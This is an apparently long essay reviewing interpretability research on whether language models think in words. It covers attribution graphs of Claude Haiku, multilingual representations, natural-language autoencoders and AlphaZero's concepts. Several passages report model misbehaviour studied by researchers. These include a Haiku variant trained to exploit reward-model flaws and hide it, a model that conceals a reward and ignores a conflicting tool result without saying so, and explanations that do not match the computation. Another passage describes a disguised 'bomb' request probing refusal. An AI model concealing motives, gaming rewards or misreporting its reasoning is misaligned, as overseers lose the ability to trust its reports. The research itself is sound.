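When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but the researchers evidently can't predict every digit.

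The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had started at minute 6 and would last 38 or 39 minutes. Using the same entry in such different settings counts as inference under the permissive definition of thought, though on a narrow subject.

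The researchers also asked the model how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, and they don't carry anything. They don't need to, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten. The model did combine 6 with 9, as it said, but the rest of its explanation doesn't describe how it found the answer.

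This is the clearest case of a model's explanation not matching its computation. The researchers could examine the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so they had to guess much less than usual about what each feature means. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer, as a chain of thought might.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than deceit for why Haiku's account doesn't match its method. The model learned to explain sums by imitating text in which people describe carrying the one, but it learned to do them through practice at predicting answers. That practice rewarded any procedure that worked, whether or not it matched the explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that human explanations gave the model no hints about how to do sums in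 its head. Haiku was not lying, because a liar has the true account available and gives a different one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Haiku had any representation of its own method that it could have reported.

The computation depends on human notation, though it doesn't consist of English sentences. Last digits are useful only because people write numbers in base ten. A model trained on the texts of a society that counted in twelves would presumably learn a different table. Like Haiku, S.A. and S.O., the men with aphasia, relied on digits. The description "ends in 6" may be only a convenient label. Ameisen and colleagues note that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe addition in language models as geometric operations on numbers arranged along a helix, and that the two descriptions largely agree.

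### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Texas is the unstated middle step, like "spider" in the sentence about webs, and it appears in the graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and the two groups together promote "Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original sentence with these, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with some places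 that aren't American states, although the researchers sometimes had to insert those features more strongly.

The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", which suggests that the model has partly memorised the answer and uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true workings were known, transcoders of this kind could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step effects, and that the training penalty on active features encouraged them to do so. The apparent shortcut may therefore hide intermediate steps. The evidence for the "Texas" step is stronger, because this kind of error removes steps rather than adding them, and because the exchange changed the answer in Claude itself.

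These features don't correspond neatly to the word "Texas". One of them responds to text about law and government in the state, so it is narrower than the word. The researchers also give separate labels, such as "say Austin", to features that mainly promote a particular token. The "Texas" features have no such label, and in this sentence they help select a capital. The evidence fits a concept that the model could use without being about to name it, though a defender of silent English could still say that the model had the word in mind.

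### A rhyme chosen before its line

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

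When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", which made sense but did not rhyme. The same change at other tokens did not affect the ending. In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

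The planned word also shaped the words before it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features made a comparison more likely, which helps explain why the model wrote "like". In another poem, the model followed a line about moonlight with one about a peaceful night. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" as the planned word, the second line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words it plans.

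A rhyme depends on how a word sounds in a particular language. The French word for rabbit, *lapin*, doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the plan had to be tied to an English word. This case is the closest in the study to silent speech, and someone who holds that thinking is done in words can reasonably cite it as evidence. But inserting the "rabbit" feature into one poem produced a line that ended in "hare", so the feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as its sound.

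In another experiment, the model wrote a word before it had put the word together internally. The researchers gave it a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it how to make one. The features for each letter contributed separately to the output, and the researchers found no earlier state that combined them into the idea of a bomb. The model usually spelled the word correctly, but it had about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMH". It recognised the request as dangerous only after writing the word and beginning to answer, and it refused at the start of its next sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately. This supports the assistance claim, at least for models, because writing the word gave the model access to a concept it had not yet formed in its hidden states.

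### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence that called for the opposite of "small", once each in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar: in all three, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features represented the language of the sentence and helped select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, although only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

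The researchers could change each part of the computation separately. They took features for synonyms from an English sentence and put them in place of the features for opposites. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, again taken from an English sentence, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Some of these changes required feature activity well above normal. The researchers inserted the synonym features at six times their normal activity, and about four times was enough to change the answer in each language.

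To see whether languages commonly share features, Anthropic's researchers translated paragraphs on many topics. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. They reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

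Anthropic calls this shared space a kind of universal "language of thought". The phrase is Fodor's, and the experiments support it only in part. They show more structure than the spider experiment did, because the researchers could exchange the operation while keeping the word it applied to, and the reverse. But Fodor's inner code has a grammar, and finding the opposite of one word doesn't require one. What the experiments do count against is the idea that the model thinks in whichever language it happens to be writing.

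### Whether the shared space leans towards English

The idea that models think in English is older than this study. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was almost 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In one test, the model had to translate a word such as the French *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version, the lens showed no suitable word in the first 40 of its 80 layers. From layer 41 to 70, the leading candidate was the English "flower". The Chinese word took over only in the last ten layers.

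Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama's middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to others because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, "flower" is the nearest label for a state that is not itself an English word. They did not conclude that Llama translates into English, thinks, and translates back, because most of the hidden state in those layers pointed in directions that barely affect the scores for tokens, and the lens cannot read that part.

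Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued more firmly for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four newer models write whole sentences in other languages, and used the lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% in Aya 23, which had trained on 23 languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 they seldom appeared for prepositions and articles. If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, the prepositions and articles should appear in English too, so the results fit the idea that models use concepts with English labels better than the idea that they silently compose in English.

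Their second experiment is harder to explain away. They steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by computing a vector from example sentences and adding it to the hidden states. A vector from English examples worked better for producing a French sentence about animals than one from French examples. If the representation were completely neutral between languages, the language of the examples should make little difference. Models may represent English text more accurately, so that English examples give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept, but that would also be a kind of advantage for English.

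However, a shared space does not depend on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of five languages. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all of them). In their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers scored highest whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. The same happened in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the study used the same kind of transcoder as Anthropic's, so it shares the method's weaknesses.

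Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar compromise for Haiku. They think its middle features are genuinely multilingual but English is the default output. Features for largeness have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on additional features for saying the word in the given language.

Later experiments on other models support the idea of a default language. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing two models towards English was much easier than pushing them away from it. When the researchers removed the signal that kept a model writing in Spanish or Chinese, it went back to English. They suspect the cause is the amount of English in the training text, but have not shown this. In one case from *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), where the intended language was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian,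 the total probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. This seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' finding about small words, but the measure counted any English function word, not just the equivalent of the Norwegian word that was due, so the result is better evidence of a default language than of translation.

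The default language need not be English alone. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied a model given English recordings and English instructions. Of the middle-layer readings that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese, and a single idea such as "music" could appear in five languages at once. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that English dominated the later half of Llama 2, while BLOOM, another multilingual model, gave a more varied mixture of languages. The BLOOM result is less reliable because the plain logit lens is known to work badly on that model.

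These results are better explained by a set of concepts shared across languages than by silent thinking in English. The models seem to put those concepts into words most easily in the languages that dominated their training. But a bias towards English could also affect what a model thinks. For example, it might treat two ideas as more similar because English uses one word for both. Wendler and colleagues suggest experiments on such differences between languages, which would test whether the bias changes a model's conclusions as well as its choice of words.

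### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from those successes, so the cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but not how common they are. Even in a successful case, the researchers explain only a small part of the computation.

The method leaves a large gap because it copies the attention weights from the original model. It can trace what information moved between positions, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They suspect that attention plays a similarly central role in a wide variety of prompts.

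The transcoder also fails to reproduce some of what the perceptrons do, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The missing part appears in the graphs as error terms, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. When the researchers disguised a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly everything at the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace why the model refused.

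The features may not match the concepts that people care about. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. They also mislabelled features. From ordinary text alone, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5, and they found the error only because arithmetic let them check every case. They couldn't do this for features like "Texas" or "smallness". Interventions partly guard against such errors, but the graphs' predictions become much less accurate many layers after the change.

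Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since reported replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for studying features. The published cases have a bias that matters for the dispute about language, and more replications would not remove it. Researchers understand a feature when they can describe it in a few words, and they publish the graphs they understand. If some of a model's reasoning uses states that no short phrase describes, that reasoning is more likely to end up among the error terms and unexplained prompts than among the published cases.

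## Tools that put a model's hidden states into words

The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are biased toward states that people can describe, as are other interpretability tools. Such a tool has to put a hidden state into a form people can read, which usually means words. It can recover a good deal that the model's output leaves out. But if the output is a lossy translation of the hidden states, a description of those states may lose some of the same information.

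In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to guess a blogger's age, the period a book came from, or the native language of someone writing in English, using documents that didn't give the answer away. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with almost all of them Qwen did better when it read another program's descriptions of Qwen's hidden states than when it read the document. The hidden states apparently contained clues that Qwen failed to use when it answered from the document. So a model's answers can leave out information that is easy to put into words, since the descriptions expressed these clues and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone.

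Researchers use several kinds of tool to recover such information, and they tend to go wrong in different ways.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A hidden state | A verdict on one concept chosen in advance | Detecting information that the model never uses |
| Sparse autoencoder | A hidden state | A few active features, which people then label | A wrong label, or no feature for the concept |
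| Activation oracle | A hidden state and a question | An answer in sentences | A guess based on the question or the surrounding text |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A hidden state | A short description in sentences | Invented details |

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To build a probe for whether a text is about spiders, a researcher collects hidden states from texts about spiders and from other texts. An algorithm then finds a direction w such that, for a hidden state h, w · h is above some threshold for the first group and below it for the second. The probe can detect only what the researcher thought to look for. Fedzechkina and colleagues had to train probes for the colours of background objects to learn that hidden states recorded those colours.

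A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so researchers still need to intervene, here by adding some multiple of w to the hidden state to see whether the output changes. But a large enough change in almost any direction may disturb the output, so careful researchers also try random directions for comparison.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted inner code. In a sparse one, the restriction is that only a few units of the code can be active at once, so the network has to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

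h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ.

Each d is a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. (The cross-layer transcoder behind the Haiku graphs is a closely related method.) Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few features. It doesn't reward features for making sense to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

People, or other models, therefore have to label the features afterwards, as they did for the Haiku graphs. They can test a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. But a wrong label can pass this test if it describes something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to. If every passage of bad news in the sample also contains an apology, a feature for apologies could easily be labeled "bad news".

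A sparse autoencoder may also have no feature for the concept that matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models (the programs that score a model's replies during training) and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the researchers found none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

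### Asking a model about hidden states

Sentences can express combinations of ideas that no dictionary of features contains. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take in another model's hidden states and answer questions about them. In an example from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025), the model under study had learned a game in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle revealed both the secret word and the aim of the game.

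To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, and these usually come from the text that produced the hidden state. This makes the oracle's correct answers hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

The question can also distort the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests the answer.

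### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Like a sparse autoencoder, a *natural-language autoencoder* compresses a hidden state into a code and rebuilds the state from the code, but its code is ordinary English. It does this without being given a question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study.

The first part, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. In that prompt, the hidden state h replaces one token's usual vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The second part, the *reconstructor*, is a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from. It receives only those snippets, and a simple learned formula turns its last hidden state into an estimate of h, written ĥ.

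Untrained copies can't do this, and the verbalizer at first produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both parts on these guesses. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer describes many hidden states, and an algorithm makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild those states accurately. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to rebuild them more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style, because without such a restraint the two parts could develop a code that only they could decode.

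The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if the squared distance from the original is 0.50 for the average and 0.15 for the rebuilt vectors, the score is 0.70.

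After training on Claude's guesses, the autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. The finished versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score for Google's Gemma 3 27B autoencoder rose similarly, from 0.38 to 0.71. By this measure, the finished versions' descriptions lost 20 to 40% of what distinguishes one hidden state from another.

### What the rebuilding error measures

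That 20 to 40% includes losses besides any part of the model's thinking that words can't express. Either part of the tool may do its job badly, and the description has to stay under about 500 tokens. The score also kept rising as training went on, though more and more slowly. The error is therefore at most an upper limit on the loss that no description of that length could avoid.

The score also ignores how much each error affects the model's output, so a large error in a direction that never affects the output counts more than a small error in a direction that decides the answer. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest scores of the three Claude versions, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information that the researchers expected to find. The three models differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a better score doesn't guarantee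 a more useful description.

A high score also doesn't show that a hidden state's content is linguistic. The text and the model's parameters determine every hidden state, so a verbalizer could in principle just repeat the text and let the reconstructor recompute the state. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by training a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the original text, and it scored 0.64. One of their autoencoders, which took hidden states from twelve positions at once, scored about 0.8, but its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Words can therefore identify most of a hidden state without describing what the model has computed from the text.

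Anthropic's descriptions also sometimes quote their source, but they can't reproduce all of it because many source texts exceed the 500-token limit. The descriptions don't seem to rely on a secret code either. Shuffling a description's snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly uses their meaning.

The descriptions may still be mostly about the text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a researcher named Anurin found that the publicly released autoencoders act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions of another model's hidden states, though roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from the main stage of training was lost. If the descriptions mostly reflected one model's own way of processing a text, they should be much less useful to another model.

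### Fluent and wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

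In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though a false claim should make the hidden state harder to rebuild. When *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the method on three open models, false claims became more common as rebuilding improved.

Šekrst and Geld explain why rebuilding is a poor test of truth. A description might say that the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may already be enough to rebuild the vector. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector. A false claim can therefore score well because it is close to the right topic. Anthropic's own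 results fit this account. Deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports a case in which the rebuilding depended on the wording of a false claim.

When Bazzani and Mossing had another model penalise false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer, and a vague claim is less likely to be false. Penalising false claims only for a short period at the end of training worked better, making claims about the text more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The researchers also found that long training could harm some of the most relevant results. In one test, Qwen had to answer a mathematics problem immediately, and they checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method for solving it. Performance on this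 test improved early in training and then declined, even as rebuilding continued to improve.

People can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about the model's thinking. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can add conclusions of its own. In the study of the model with a hidden motive, the autoencoder's explanations often mentioned flaws in reward models, which helped AI agents discover the motive without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model and its parameters contained the same knowledge, so some of those mentions may have come from the verbalizer itself rather than from the hidden states.

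### Checks that don't depend on the description

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Because the method's descriptions can contain false claims, that phrase is too strong for any description that other evidence doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means.

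Researchers used descriptions of the model's hidden states to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. Circuit tracing supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

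The researchers can also test a description by editing it. They repeated the rhyming experiment with Opus 4.6 and took the description of the hidden state at the end of the line about the carrot. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the original hidden state made the model end its next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Editing the description therefore gave a direction that affected the rhyme, though perhaps only by making the new words more likely.

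A second edit is harder to explain that way. Opus received a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the model's hidden state, it gave more odd numbers. A random vector had less effect. They conclude that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change might work like an extra instruction, so the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The result is also fragile, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

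An intervention can therefore show that a state matters without showing that the description of it is right. To decide between two descriptions, researchers need a case where the descriptions predict different behaviour. They can't run this test if nobody can put the state's content into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, although other tools can detect it. They also acknowledge that the descriptions currently give no insight into the geometry of a model's states, such as the helix on which some models seem to arrange numbers.

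### Teaching a chess program's concepts without words

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. AlphaZero plays better than any human but never learned a language it could use to explain its moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. (Lisa Schut also led the study of whether multilingual models think in English.) They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves, since these were likely to require knowledge that the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They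 then looked for a direction v in the network's hidden states that separated the two at every step:

v · h(chosen line) ≥ v · h(rejected line).

Many directions can satisfy the inequality, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours directions with few non-zero entries, and so simpler concepts. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

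A concept also had to be teachable. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger program's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test the rest for novelty, the researchers rebuilt each concept's direction from hidden states in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from hidden states in human games. They kept a concept only if the error was smaller with AlphaZero's games. This test also uses rebuilding error, but it rebuilds the direction without first describing it in words.

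Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They first tried to find the best move in each position. They then saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

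The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each test contained only 12 or 16 positions, so these differences are smaller than they look. The last grandmaster's improvement was one extra correct answer. Together, the four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards.

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to AlphaZero's style or because the second set of positions was easier. One could test for these effects by showing some players AlphaZero's moves for unrelated concepts and seeing whether they improved as much.

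One of the concepts shows what a verbal description might lose. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that left a weakness near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. That description fits many good chess moves and probably wouldn't help anyone find this one. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four positions for the concept but in two of the four new ones.

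If the gains are real, people can learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it. AlphaZero's training involved no language, so its concepts did not come from words. If choosing a plan in chess counts as inference, AlphaZero's play is inference without language, though on a very narrow subject. The grandmasters are weaker evidence of thought without language. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, they could often explain in writing why a move was good, and they may have put the idea into words while learning it. They also already knew many named chess concepts.

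The study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, because the researchers kept only those they could teach to a weaker program. The concepts they discarded were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Some may have applied to only one position, or the weaker program may already have known them, and teaching a program is different from teaching a person. One grandmaster seemed not to learn a concept that involved valuing space over material. They found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that learning the concept may take more examples.

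## Reasoning written out, and reasoning kept in vectors

Language models usually answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning. The words may be part of the thinking, as written working is when someone does a long sum on paper. Or they may only describe thinking that happens in the hidden states, in which case the benefit comes from the extra computation the model does while writing. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by replacing the words with dots or vectors.

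### Why one pass can be too short

A model with 80 layers sends every token through all of them, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to an equation. Each layer can build on the one below, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another in a single pass. Writing a step down lets the model go beyond this limit, because the next pass can use the written token as input.

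Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 3. A model that writes out the row after every swap produces

ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → CEBDA,

and never has to carry out more than one swap at a time. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers the general case, in which each instruction can rearrange the whole row. With five or more cups, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow lists of every length unless two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. NC¹ contains those that circuits can solve when the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's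 length. Most computer scientists believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

The logarithm comes from combining swaps in pairs. One part of a layer can combine the first swap with the second while another part combines the third with the fourth, and the next layer can combine the results. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about ten rounds, and a list of a million takes about twenty. A deep model could therefore follow quite long lists in one pass, if it learned this method in training. The theorem rules out only a model with a fixed number of layers that works for lists of any length.

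A long enough chain of thought removes the limit. If the chain can be any length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proofs, the written tokens record the machine's state and memory. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) points out that the transformer stays inside TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

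These proofs don't require the tokens to belong to a language. The tokens have to record the current state of the computation, and "CEBDA" does this as well as an English sentence would. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) makes the comparison with computer memory in its title. So partial necessity is true of standard transformers only in an odd sense, since they need to write tokens to solve long problems whose steps depend on one another, but those tokens needn't be words.

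Models can also do a good deal of reasoning in one pass. *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems without writing any working. It solved about half of the problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that successive models could solve about half the time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are rough, since Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

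### Speech for oneself

Young children often talk to themselves while they play. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation by children who had not yet learned what a listener needs, and that mature conversation eventually replaced it. Lev Vygotsky thought that children talk to themselves to solve problems, and that this talk fades to a mutter and then becomes the silent inner speech of adults.

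In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner illustrates Vygotsky's view with children who learn to tie their shoes by reciting a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme helps a child remember the order of the steps and stay focused, but the tying isn't done in words. Vygotsky also thought that people could reason in self-directed speech, because it provides words for causes and grammar for relations. His view therefore combines the claim that language assists thought with something closer to Plato's view. The assistance need not come from speech alone, since people who report little inner speech can switch between tasks as well as anyone else.

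A chain of thought looks like self-directed speech because the model uses what it writes as input. But a child's rhyme guides her hands and attention, which are not linguistic, whereas a chatbot's written reasoning mostly goes back into the network that wrote it. Buckner thinks a language model on its own is a poor candidate for a whole mind. It has no lasting memories, stable goals or senses, and it blends the perspectives of the millions of people who wrote its training text. He proposes using one as the inner speech of a larger system, where its sentences would coordinate other parts. He borrows a list of jobs language could do there from the philosopher Andy Clark, including labelling things to make them easier to remember, directing attention, and holding a plan in a form the system can revise.

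Google's "Inner Monologue" robot shows how this might work. Separate networks identify the objects in view and detect whether an action has succeeded, and they add their reports in English to a language model's prompt. The model then writes the next instruction. When someone asked the robot to put every block in a bowl of a different colour, the model first wrote out which block should go where, and the robot then moved them one by one. When the model was given a hint that a block was too heavy to lift, it proposed finding a lighter one.

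This resembles Carruthers's idea that language joins information from specialised faculties. Unlike a single transformer, a robot made of separate networks needs some common format, and English is convenient because the language model can already use it. But other formats are possible, and Buckner also describes an image generator whose networks pass each other numerical codes for parts of a picture.

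His other main example is "Tree of Thoughts", a system in which GPT-4 writes several possible next steps, scores them and continues with the best. Researchers tested it on the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 alone solved 7.3% of the puzzles, and the system solved 74%. But the system also ran the model many more times, so the improvement could come from the words, the search or the additional computation.

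### Dots in place of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated the effect of the words from that of the computation by replacing a model's written steps with a row of dots. These *filler tokens* carry no information, but the model still computes hidden states at each dot, and later positions can use them.

In Pfau and colleagues' main task, a model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether there are any three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. They trained a tiny transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, it was right every time with dots, but without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as much training.

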